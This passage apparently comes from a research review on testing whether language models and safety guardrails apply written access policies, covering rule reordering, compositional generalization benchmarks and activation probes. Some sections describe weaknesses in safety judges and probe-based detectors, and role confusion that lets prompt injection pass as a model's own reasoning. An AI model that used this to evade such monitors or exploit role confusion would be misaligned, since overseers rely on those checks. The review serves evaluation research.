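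| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.13% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.66% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.73% |

DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell 7.4 points when the rules were reordered, the largest drop, so rule position clearly affected its verdicts. But it had the highest accuracy in the original order. It was also more consistent than Qwen3-4B without reasoning, and slightly more accurate after reordering.

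That last comparison is uncertain because the paper describes the average inconsistently. The table's caption refers to three perturbed orders, while the text includes the original order among the three. If the average includes the original order, accuracy on the reordered lists alone was about 70.5% for DynaGuard-8B and 71.4% for Qwen3-4B. Either way, the two models' accuracies ended up close, which only weakly supports the claim that training damaged the ability to read policies.

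GuardReasoner-3B became more accurate after reordering, even though its verdicts were inconsistent on about a third of the examples. Accuracy can stay the same or rise when verdicts are unstable, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. Studies that test reordering should therefore report consistency as well as accuracy.

### Separating the effect of an edit from noise

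A model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured this noise in models that judge whether an agent's actions comply with a safety policy. They ran each prompt three times before editing the policies, and GPT-5.4-mini gave conflicting verdicts in 6.8% of pairs of identical runs.

Weng and colleagues then rewrote the policies in ways that three human annotators agreed preserved the meaning. One rewrite moved exceptions out of individual rules and into a section at the start. Beyond noise, this changed 2.7% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini and between 6.4% and 9.1% for three other small commercial models. None of these rewrites had an effect beyond noise on the larger GPT-5.6-sol.

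In another test, Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers and committee notes. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". These figures still include noise, which probably accounts for much of the 10.5% from GPT-5.4-mini.

Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed far more verdicts, between 32% and 71%, nearly all in the expected direction. The meaningful edits had several times the effect of the meaningless ones, although Weng and colleagues describe the models as reacting to both with comparable strength. These models use the content of a policy, but its layout also influences some of their decisions. For the clinic, moving the interns' exception within the policy could affect decisions even if the permissions stay the same.

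### Tests that edit policies in both directions

Li and colleagues' removal test only makes policies more lenient, which favours a model that answers "safe" by default. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, tested edits in both directions. Their benchmark has 500 examples for each of four cases, depending on the verdict under a default safety policy and under the policy actually supplied. The table gives accuracy for an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and for SingGuard, a guardrail trained on changing policies, when it reasons before answering:

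| Default verdict → correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

SingGuard's rate of "safe" answers was 48 points higher when no rule applied than when one did, compared with 26 points for the untrained model. The untrained model looks slightly better on the "unsafe → safe" examples alone, but it also wrongly answered "safe" on 47.6% of the "unsafe → unsafe" examples, where a supplied rule still forbade the content. SingGuard's difference was 44 points even when it answered without reasoning, so the extra reasoning doesn't explain most of its advantage.

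*PolicyShiftGuard* tests image moderation by pairing a policy that permits an image with another that blocks it and scoring the two decisions together. The paired score can reveal failures that don't show up in F1. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an existing guardrail, had an F1 of 59.2 but a paired score of only 3.2. Training that included matched pairs of policies raised another model's paired score from 4.8 to 72.1.

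Training on policies can also harm a model. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports that models tuned on a single fixed policy overfit to it and lost some of their basic ability to follow instructions. That fits the fixed-answer hypothesis, but DynaGuard was trained on tens of thousands of policies, so that explanation doesn't obviously apply to it.

The closest test from access control is by Jing and colleagues, who keep the operation and the written policy fixed and change the evidence of permission. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard both decided all 160 test cases correctly. Training a model to read policies evidently doesn't prevent it from responding to changes in that evidence. However, this test changes the facts the rules apply to, so a model could pass it and still fail when someone rewrites a rule.

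### Scoring answers by the old policy

Suppose a model trained on Policy A makes many mistakes when the prompt contains Policy B. To find out whether Policy A still influences the model, a tester can give it Policy B but score its answers by Policy A. A high score on requests where the policies disagree shows that it does. Experiments with rule-following games were the first to use this method.

Requests on which the old and new policies agree can't show which one the model is following, because an answer is either right under both or wrong under both. On the remaining requests, if the model must choose between "permit" and "deny", every answer that is wrong under the new policy is right under the old one. The scores under the two policies then add up to 100%, so the old-policy score adds no information. It becomes useful when some answers are unusable, or when the model can also do something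 else, such as ask for approval, because it then separates a return to the old policy from other failures.

If half the edits grant access and half remove it, a model that permits everything will match the old policy 50% of the time without having learned it, so a 50% score isn't evidence that the model still follows the old policy. The tester should also score the model from before it was trained on Policy A. If that version agreed with Policy A just as often, the trained model's answers may come from general knowledge.

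### Both measures on 100 clinic requests

Suppose the clinic trains a model with Policy A in every prompt, then tests it on 100 requests. In 20 of them, a billing clerk asks for a balance, which Policy A permits and Policy B denies. In another 20, an intern asks for a diagnosis, which Policy A denies and Policy B permits. Both policies permit 30 of the remaining requests and deny the other 30.

The clinic first runs the 40 requests that should change with Policy A in the prompt. It then runs all 100 with Policy B. The table shows invented results for five possible models. The first four columns of numbers count correct answers with Policy B in the prompt:

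| Model | Clerk requests (20) | Intern requests (20) | Unchanged requests (60) | All (100) | Changed requests right under both policies (40) | Changed requests still answered by Policy A (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy perfectly | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Repeats Policy A | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Permits everything | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Denies everything | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
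| Partly applies the new policy | 12 | 5 | 57 | 74 | 16 | 21 |

The last model's overall accuracy of 74% comes mostly from requests whose answers didn't need to change. It answered 57 of those 60 correctly (95%), but only 17 of the 40 whose answers should have changed (42.5%).

To calculate the rate of correct changes, the clinic also needs the answers under Policy A. Suppose the last model got 38 of the 40 right with Policy A in the prompt, and 16 of those 38 changed correctly under Policy B. Its rate of correct changes is 16/38, or 42%. The same 16 are 40% of all 40 pairs. The two percentages are close because the model made few errors under Policy A. They would differ widely for a model like Qwen3-4B, which missed most violations before the edit, so a tester should report both.

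Of the model's answers to the 40 changed requests, 21 (52.5%) match Policy A and two are unusable. A model that permits everything would match 50%, but this model can't be doing that, because it got 38 of the 40 right under Policy A and 95% of the unchanged requests right under Policy B. If it didn't favor Policy A's answers this way before training, Policy A probably still influences some of its answers.

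The model enforces the new restriction on 12 of the 20 clerk requests and gives out the balance in the other eight. It applies the interns' new permission to only five of their 20 requests, refuses 13 as the old rule required, and gives no usable answer to the other two.

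## Testing new combinations of known rules

Editing a policy one rule at a time shows whether a model uses each rule, but many access decisions depend on several rules at once. A model might apply inheritance and explicit denials correctly but still make mistakes when a decision also depends on a third rule. Compositional generalization is the ability to apply a new combination of rules correctly when training covered each rule in it.

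Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, define a fair test of this ability. Let *P* be the set of basic parts, *R* the set of ways to combine them, and *C* the set of resulting combinations. The test must satisfy

*P*_test ⊆ *P*_train, *R*_test ⊆ *R*_train, *C*_test ∩ *C*_train = ∅

Only the combinations are new. A weekday limit that never appeared in training would break the first condition.

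### SCAN, COGS and later models

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands with the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. They trained small recurrent networks, then a standard design for text, on part of the set and tested them on the rest:

| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy |
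|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, when training stopped at 22 | 20.8% |
| Every combination with "turn left", which training showed only alone | 90.3% |
| Every combination with "jump", which training showed only alone | 1.2% |

The last two tests look almost identical, but the action LTURN also appeared in training as part of other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only with the bare command "jump". When Lake and Baroni added eight combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks needed training examples of an action in several contexts before they could use it in new ones.

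Even the 90% result didn't come from applying a rule consistently. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes similar findings for convolutional networks, which recombined SCAN's parts better but still made unsystematic errors.

Kim and Linzen extended the idea to the meaning of English sentences in *COGS* (2020). In one of their tests, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" appears only as an object in training but as a subject at test time. The models they tried did worse on new combinations of familiar structures than on new pairings of a familiar word with a familiar structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares the easier kind to filling in a fixed template. At the clinic, putting a different role into "___ may read names" fills a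 template, while combining inheritance with delegation for the first time creates a new structure.

Fu and Liu tried the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two language models from 2024. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that followed a supervised warm-up and rewarded only exactly correct answers. GeoQuery and CFQ, two of their datasets, ask for database queries, which makes them the closest to Klisura and colleagues' task. The table gives exact-match accuracy, averaged over three runs:

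| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, with RL | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

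These models were trained on far more text than the 2017 networks, yet they did about as badly on SCAN's longer sequences. They also scored lower on "turn left", although that comparison is rough because Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command until it made up a tenth of the training examples. The better scores on COGS and CFQ show that fine-tuned models can often recombine familiar parts, at least when the outputs don't get longer.

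Fu and Liu found that when supervised models got a new combination wrong, the models often reproduced a structure that was common in training. A model trained on permission rules might likewise treat an unfamiliar combination of rules as if it were the closest combination in its training data. This is an inference, since none of these datasets contains access policies.

Training a model on more combinations generally helps it handle new ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reviews studies in which broad training coverage and larger models led to success on unseen combinations, and others in which coverage alone was not enough. Most of those studies used supervised or tightly controlled settings.

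### Four kinds of rule at the clinic

Authorization is compositional because each clause of a policy has a fixed effect and the decision combines those effects. Models can make mistakes with even two levels of permission. Klisura and colleagues found that models sometimes permitted a query because the user could read the table, even though one of its columns was restricted.

Suppose Dana, an intern at the clinic, asks to read a diagnosis. Every test policy lets clinicians read diagnoses and also contains some of these rules:

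- Inheritance: interns inherit the clinicians' permissions.
- Denial: interns may not read diagnoses.
- Delegation, in which one user passes a permission to another: Dr Lind, a clinician, lets Dana read diagnoses.
- Time limit: one of the three clauses above applies only until 6 p.m.

The precedence rule extends the one in Policy A:

1. Ignore any clause whose time limit has passed.
2. If a remaining clause denies the request, deny it.
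3. Otherwise, if a remaining clause permits it directly, through inheritance or by delegation, permit it.
4. Otherwise, deny it.

A model could instead skip this procedure and score the clauses. It would add one point for inheritance and one for delegation, subtract one for a denial and one for an expired time limit, and permit the request if the total is above zero. The table shows what this model would do at 7 p.m. after training on every pair of rule types. A clause marked "expired" counts as two types because it includes a time limit.

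| Rules in the policy | In training? | Correct decision | Count | Counting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance, denial | Yes | Deny | 0 | Deny |
| Inheritance, delegation | Yes | Permit | 2 | Permit |
| Delegation, denial | Yes | Deny | 0 | Deny |
| Inheritance (expired) | Yes | Deny | 0 | Deny |
| Delegation (expired) | Yes | Deny | 0 | Deny |
| Denial (expired) | Yes | Deny: nothing permits it | −2 | Deny |
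| Inheritance, delegation, denial | No | Deny | 1 | Permit (wrong) |
| Inheritance, denial (expired) | No | Permit | −1 | Deny (wrong) |
| Delegation, denial (expired) | No | Permit | −1 | Deny (wrong) |
| Inheritance (expired), denial | No | Deny | −1 | Deny |
| Delegation (expired), denial | No | Deny | −1 | Deny |
| Inheritance, delegation (expired) | No | Permit | 1 | Permit |
| Inheritance (expired), delegation | No | Permit | 1 | Permit |

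The counting model gets all six pairs right but only four of the seven arrangements of three types. One of its errors is a false permit, which occurs because two permissive clauses outnumber a denial. It also gets every pair right before 6 p.m., so no amount of training or testing on pairs would reveal the problem. The only triple that reveals it before 6 p.m. is inheritance, delegation and denial.

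A first split could therefore train on all six pairs and hold out the four triples. For the test to be fair, the prompt must state the precedence rule, because the pairs don't show whether one denial beats two permissions. Without the written rule, a model could reasonably guess that it should count permissions against denials. The tester should also report results for each triple separately.

A second split holds out longer inheritance chains. In a two-link chain, for example, trainees inherit from interns, who inherit from clinicians. The clinic could train on chains of one or two links and test on chains of three to five. Half of the chains in each set should have one link that points to an unrelated role, so that the permission never reaches the user. Otherwise a model could answer correctly by permitting every request that comes with a chain.

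Zisad generated the training data for the class-management model to cover combinations of policies that rarely occur in real logs. A trainer who wants a reliable product has good reason to include every combination, but to the extent that Zisad succeeded, there were no unseen combinations left to test.

### A model that learned to count rules

The counting model is invented, but *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found a real model using a similar shortcut. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on simple logic problems. Each problem gives facts about Alice, such as that she is smart, and rules, such as that anyone smart and cautious is sad. The model has to predict whether another statement about Alice follows. The problems take zero to six steps of reasoning.

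The team generated 560,000 problems with each of two programs. The rule-first program picked facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers. The answer-first program decided which statements should be true and then picked facts and rules to match. Both could produce any problem in the set, so a model that had learned the logic should do equally well on problems from either program. The table gives BERT's accuracy:

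| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

A model trained on both kinds of problem did well on both, but it scored 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly altered answer-first program. By setting the weights by hand, Zhang and colleagues showed that a BERT-sized network has the capacity to solve every problem perfectly, but training didn't find such a solution.

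Part of the explanation is that adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer. Among rule-first problems with 80 rules, 92.7% of the answers were "true", so a model could do well by counting rules. When the team rebalanced the training data to remove most of this pattern, accuracy on six-step answer-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. The remaining gap presumably came from other patterns, such as the number of facts or the average length of the rules. Removing these as well quickly becomes impractical. In one example, balancing one pattern required generating at least 5.5 times as many problems, and balancing three together required at least 55.6 times as many.

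The same pattern arises in access control. Adding a permission to a policy can only increase the number of permitted requests, and adding a denial that overrides permissions can only reduce it. Randomly generated policies will therefore tend to produce data in which the number of permissive clauses predicts the decision. Since a tester can't remove every such pattern, it makes sense to generate the test policies with a program that works differently from the one used for the training data. BERT is much weaker than current models, but the shortcut comes from the structure of the problems, so a newer model could also learn it.

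### OrgAccess

OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, tests prompted models on company permissions that apply at the same time. Industry professionals reduced an initial list of 70 draft permissions, based on security standards, to 40. These include location limits, contractor expiry dates, delegated authority and conflicts between a user's roles. Each case lists a user's permissions and a request, and the model must answer "full", "partial" or "rejected".

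The benchmark has three difficulty levels. The 40,000 easy cases each focus on one permission, although most also list a department, an access level and some allowed actions. The 10,000 medium cases use 100 combinations of three permissions, and the 20,000 hard cases use 200 combinations of five.

Klisura and colleagues later ran GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark in two ways. In the single-step version, the model gave its answer directly. In the two-step version, one call planned which permissions mattered and another checked the plan against fixed rules. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers:

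| Model and test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original test | .77 | .64 | .26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, original test | .76 | .66 | .26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, original test | .62 | .50 | .19 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Klisura and colleagues, single-step | .29 | .23 | .20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Klisura and colleagues, two-step | .38 | .29 | .25 |

Scores fall steeply on the hard cases, and the creators conclude that models can't reason about interacting permissions. That doesn't fully explain the results, because ten smaller models were right on only 13% to 22% of the hard cases. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right on about a third, and always giving the most common answer would do at least as well. A model that couldn't combine the permissions should do no worse than guessing, so something else must be pushing these models' answers away from the labels.

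The labels may be part of the problem, because they don't apply a precedence rule consistently. A language model wrote most of the cases and their answers, and scripts and experts then checked them. In one published example, the label is "partial", but according to the explanation the contractor's request must be rejected. Two other examples each combine an allowed task with a forbidden one, but their labels differ. A supervisor who asks to review project timelines and update a marketing strategy gets "partial", while a benefits specialist who asks for a pay report and an update to salary structures gets "rejected".

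The prompt also makes a large difference. On the easy cases, GPT-4o-mini scored .62 in the original test and .29 in the single-step retest. The original test's prompt explained when "partial" was appropriate, and models used that answer too often. In the retest, GPT-4o-mini mostly defaulted to rejection, and its F1 for "full" was zero on the medium and hard cases. The fixed rules in the two-step version helped at every difficulty level, but they allowed "partial" only for location and collaboration limits, while the benchmark's labels use it more broadly.

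All these scores come from models without permission training, and the models are old enough that the scores are weak evidence about current ones. A researcher could use OrgAccess to study permission training by fine-tuning a model on the easy cases and testing it on the combinations, but would first need to correct the labels, ideally with a policy engine. Lake and Baroni's "jump" result also suggests including some combinations in the training data, because a model may fail on combinations if it has only seen each permission alone.

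### Long inputs, hard reasoning or a missing skill

A model that can combine rules may still fail on a new combination because the input is longer or the reasoning takes more steps. OrgAccess can't separate these causes from difficulty combining rules, because its cases with five permissions have longer inputs and more conditions to check. If a model handled each permission correctly 66% of the time, with independent errors, it would handle three permissions correctly 29% of the time and five 13% of the time. Mistral Small 3.1 was right on 66% of the easy cases, 49% of the medium cases (three permissions) and 22% of the hard cases (five permissions). Errors on individual permissions could explain the whole decline, even if the model had no difficulty combining them.

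The older experiments also provide good evidence for this objection. Lake and Baroni found that their networks often stopped too early on long SCAN sequences. When they gave the best network the correct length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so about half of the shortfall came from not knowing when to stop. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that incidental details of the format COGS uses to write out meanings also strongly affect its scores. A permit-or-deny decision is a single word, so it avoids both problems, but a model that has to write a database query could still run into them.

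When Fu and Liu sampled many answers to each question and counted a success if any was right, supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning. The supervised models could often produce the correct combination, but they ranked a wrong answer higher. They therefore had some of the skill, but would still fail a clinic that acts on the first answer.

A tester has to match the length and the number of steps to separate these causes. The "jump" test does this well, since "jump twice" is no longer or more complicated than "run twice", which the networks had seen. The networks still almost always failed. The logic problems come close to matching both. On six-step problems, BERT scored 95.5% on one program's problems and 57.3% on the other's, although both programs chose the number of rules from the same range. Neither result proves that a current model would fail this way, but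 they show that difficulty and length aren't always the cause.

The clinic could build the same control by training on all six pairs and three of the four triples. It would then test the model on new policies, some using the trained triples and others using the fourth, with irrelevant clauses added where needed to match their lengths. A model that scored 95% on the trained triples and 60% on the new one would have trouble with the new combination. If it scored 60% on both, three interacting rules would be too hard for it. Some triples may be harder than others, so the clinic should repeat the experiment with each one held out in turn. Training on triples does make the new one easier to learn, which is a reason to run the stricter split as well.

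This control doesn't work for inheritance chains, because a longer chain always takes more steps. The clinic can instead train a second copy of the model on chains of every length and test it on new policies with long chains. If the second copy succeeds where the first fails, the model can handle long chains, and the first copy failed to extend what it learned from short ones.

Lake and Baroni's random split provides this comparison for SCAN. The network design that did best across their experiments scored 99.7% when trained on sequences of every length and 13.8% when trained only on the shorter ones. Long sequences make up 19% of the commands, so even if all the errors on the random split were on long sequences, the network would have got more than 98% of the long ones right.

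## Looking for authorization inside the model

When a model gives a wrong answer on a new combination of rules, it may have failed to work out the right decision, or it may have worked it out and then written something else. Researchers can't tell which happened from the answer alone, so they also study the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at every layer for every token it reads or writes.

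### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. To build one for the clinic, a tester would run the model on a few thousand requests, save the activations at one layer for the last token of each prompt, and label each set with the correct decision. The model's own weights stay frozen. Most probes use logistic regression, which computes

P(permit) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

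Here *h* is the list of activations (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B), σ is the logistic function, and training adjusts only *w* and *b*. The weights *w* define a direction, and the probe predicts "permit" when *h* lies far enough along it. The tester then scores the probe on new requests.

A high score is consistent with several claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about permissions | Compare the score with probes trained on shuffled labels and on an untrained network |
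| The information is more than the wording of the prompt | Make every wording appear equally often with "permit" and "deny" |
| The same direction works under other policies | Freeze the probe and apply it to policies absent from its training |
| The model uses the information to decide | Change the activations along that direction and see whether the decision changes |

### Baselines for a probe's score

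In a shuffled-label control, the tester randomly reassigns the labels and trains a second probe in the same way. The second probe's score can be surprisingly high. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) trained probes to predict how Llama 3.1 8B would handle conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for at least ten sentences and a user who asks for fewer than five. The model could obey the higher-ranking instruction, the lower-ranking one or neither.

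Zeng scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a correct label gets a higher score than an incorrect one, pooled over the three outcomes. Every setting scored above 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 usually means chance, but pooling raises the baseline when one outcome is common. With a hypothetical split of 80%, 15% and 5%, a probe that gave those same three probabilities for every input would score 0.875. Zeng notes that the real outcomes were also unbalanced, so a shuffled-label score would show how much of the 0.89 came from the activations.

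A probe can also memorize a policy by itself. The clinic has nine pairs of role and column, and if the activations identify the pair, a probe may learn which pairs Policy A permits even if nothing in the model represents permission. To check for this, the tester can flip a coin to choose a label for each pair, give that label to every request for the pair, and train a second probe on these labels. If the second probe predicts the random labels on newly worded requests as well as the first probe predicted the real decisions, the first probe's high score shows only that the model recognized the role and the column.

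A linear probe can be accurate even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden numbers through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, because a large enough set of random features contains nearly anything a probe might be trained to detect.

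Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also predicting the activations from the hidden numbers. The numbers explained only about 20% of the variation in a wide random network's activations, but 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights to recover the numbers. A language model represents far more than one access decision, so a low score on this reverse test would be normal. Comparing the model with an untrained copy of itself is easier to interpret.

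### Permissions or prompts

The most detailed measurements of permissions inside a model come from *Permit*, whose team studied two ordinary language models before adding any permission training. They ran each question about a medical record twice, once as it stood and once after a system prompt that stated the user's access level. Subtracting the activations gives a shift vector:

Δ*h* = *h*(with the permission prompt) − *h*(without it)

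On a two-dimensional plot, the activations formed separate clusters for the four roles: medical practitioners, accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. When the team divided the permissions into 20 finer conditions, those with similar rules moved the activations in similar directions, and stronger permissions moved them further. A few dimensions captured most of the variation in these shifts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions captured 80% of the variation, and 56 captured 90%. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of 4,096 captured 80%.

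Each condition had its own system prompt, so the clusters may reflect the wording of the prompts. The prompts could also explain the small number of dimensions. If each one added a fixed vector to the activations, whatever the question, 20 prompts could produce shifts in at most 20 dimensions, even if the prompts had nothing to do with permissions. So 13 is unsurprising if the team counted dimensions over the same 20 conditions. *Permit* reports neither a baseline from 20 prompts on unrelated subjects nor results for several paraphrases of each permission, which would show whether the clusters persist when the wording changes.

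In an earlier paper, *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, members of the same group (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied five company departments. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the user's permission class, then scored the layer by combining the probe's accuracy with a measure of how tightly the classes clustered. The middle layers scored highest, such as layers 11 to 13 in Llama 3 8B. They describe the clusters as distinguishable but "not strictly linearly separable". Here too, the probe predicts whose permissions are in force. It doesn't predict authorization, which is whether those permissions allow a particular request.

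Researchers who study how models represent speakers have a good control for wording. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) placed identical web text inside the markers for five sources: system prompt, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output. Because the text was identical, a probe could not rely on its topic or style. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained its role probes the same way, with 630 documents for fitting and 70 for validation.

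These probes showed that a model represents the marker and the style of the text in similar ways, and that the representation follows the style when the two conflict. The model can therefore represent user text as its own reasoning if the text is written in that style. The clinic could have a similar problem if a billing clerk's request in fluent medical jargon produced activations like those from a clinician's request. A tester could check for this by having every role make requests in every style.

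To test for the decision itself, the clinic can use the two requests on which its policies disagree:

| | A billing clerk reads a balance | An intern reads a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Permit | Deny |
| Policy B | Deny | Permit |

Each policy appears once with each decision, and so does each request. A probe that detects only the policy, or only the request, will be right half the time. A probe that adds separate evidence from each can get at most three of the four cells right. A score above 75% therefore requires activations that combine the policy with the request. An untrained network's activations can contain some of these combinations by chance, so a baseline from an untrained copy is still necessary. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) uses a similar crossed design for rule compliance, pairing each scenario with a rule it breaks and a permissive counterpart. Without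 such a design, a probe could score perfectly by detecting a leak like the role names that Shu and Lin found.

Finding the policy in the activations is also not enough. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes that models store structured information as a sum of pairs, each joining content to a position. A linear probe can then recover the content at a given position. After three language models read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", probes could accurately recover the subject, verb and object. A model could plausibly store "clerks: balances" and "clinicians: diagnoses" in the same way. But a probe that recovers the clerks' entry has only found a rule, which the model must still compare with the request.

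### Moving a probe to another policy

No published study appears to have trained a probe for authorization decisions under some policies and tested it under others. The closest results are about content and instructions, and most are discouraging.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* calibrated detectors that read activations on one benchmark and tested them on others. Their average AUC was 0.849 on the original benchmark, 0.70 on others in the same family, and 0.53 in a different family, which is close to chance. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found a similar problem with probes for malicious requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. A probe that loses 99 points labels nearly every example wrongly. Vocabulary is a stronger clue to malicious content than to permissions, so an authorization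 probe might not fail in the same way, but these results show that a high score on familiar data doesn't guarantee a high score on other data.

Zeng's probes also suggest that models have no single direction for "this source has authority". Besides conflicts between system and user, Zeng tested three social contrasts: a chief executive against an intern, the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, and a majority against a minority. The probes for the social contrasts had similar weights, but the system–user probe's weights were nearly perpendicular to them, so a probe for one kind of authority may work poorly on another. Comparing weights gives only indirect evidence, because two probes can have different weights and still agree on most inputs. A direct test would be to apply the system–user probe to the prompts that contrast a chief executive with an intern.

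Even if a probe did work across policies, it might be detecting only that the permission-trained model is about to refuse. *Permit* cites evidence that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. A probe that detects an upcoming refusal would work under any policy on which the model itself does well, but would reveal nothing about how the model reached its decision.

The tester can use the model's mistakes to tell whether a probe detects the correct decision or the model's upcoming refusal. Suppose the model wrongly gives a clerk a balance under Policy B. A probe for the correct decision should still predict "deny", while a probe for refusal should predict "permit". The tester can also vary the answer format, so that the model must write "yes" for a forbidden request in half the prompts and "no" in the other half.

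### When the probe is at fault

If a probe fails under a new policy, the model may still have the right information. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts then have to overlap, so a probe can work on familiar combinations of concepts but fail on new ones.

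Suppose, for example, that a model represents three kinds of rule (denials, inheritance and delegation) in only two dimensions, as arrows of equal length at 120° to each other. When a policy contains two kinds of rule, the model adds their arrows. The sums for the three possible pairs lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

A tester trains a probe to detect denials. Each training policy combines inheritance with either a denial, which the probe should flag, or delegation, which it should not. If denial and delegation are the two axes of a graph, these policies sit at opposite corners of a square, and the natural boundary is the line halfway between them. That line passes through the corner for policies with both delegation and a denial, so the probe can't classify them, although the model represents the denial exactly as before.

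Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the same problem in simulations where they knew the true concepts. They withheld certain combinations of concepts from training, and the task was to predict whether one concept was above a threshold. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were about 83% accurate on the new combinations. Another method first learned the concept directions, then searched for the few concepts that could have produced each set of activations. It was 92% accurate, and about 97% accurate when given the true directions, so the activations contained information that the linear probes missed. With thousands of concepts, however, learning the directions became too hard, and linear probes did better than this method.

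The theory also suggests that the problem could arise in models of ordinary size. If 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Many models have around 4,000 dimensions. Both estimates ignore constant factors, and nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents.

On real language-model activations, the more elaborate method beat linear probes by only about 0.2 percentage points. Those tests did not involve new combinations, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary text. A benchmark of access policies could easily withhold them, since a program can generate policies that never combine a chosen pair of rule types. If a linear probe fails on the withheld pair, the tester should try a nonlinear probe before concluding that the model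 hasn't represented the rule.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A model can hold information that its answers don't reflect. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models to judge a web agent's proposed actions under a written policy. For each action, the correct decision was to execute it, ask for clarification or block it. After training, Llama 3.1 8B almost never asked for clarification, and did so in only 0.5% of the cases that required it.

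Yet Llama's scores for the words "ask" and "block" still distinguished the two kinds of case, with an AUC of 0.93. Hu and colleagues learned a simple correction that reweighted the model's scores for its three possible answers. Without changing the model, this raised accuracy, averaged over the three decisions, by 29 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen3-8B. Because they read output scores instead of internal activations, their results don't show where in the model the information is. But a probe could mislead in the same way, by finding a distinction that isn't reflected in the model's answers.

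Stricter tests suggested that much of the information was about the type of scenario. In one group of scenarios about transactions and permissions, a correction that combined both models' scores had an AUC of 0.48 for telling "ask" from "block", no better than chance. Hu and colleagues also built 30 sets of matched requests, with one request for each of the three decisions. The same correction got all three right in 9% of the sets, compared with 73% for Llama before fine-tuning.

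Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activations while it runs, a method called steering. They replace an activation vector *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength, and check whether the answer changes. As a control, they repeat the test with a random vector of the same length, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

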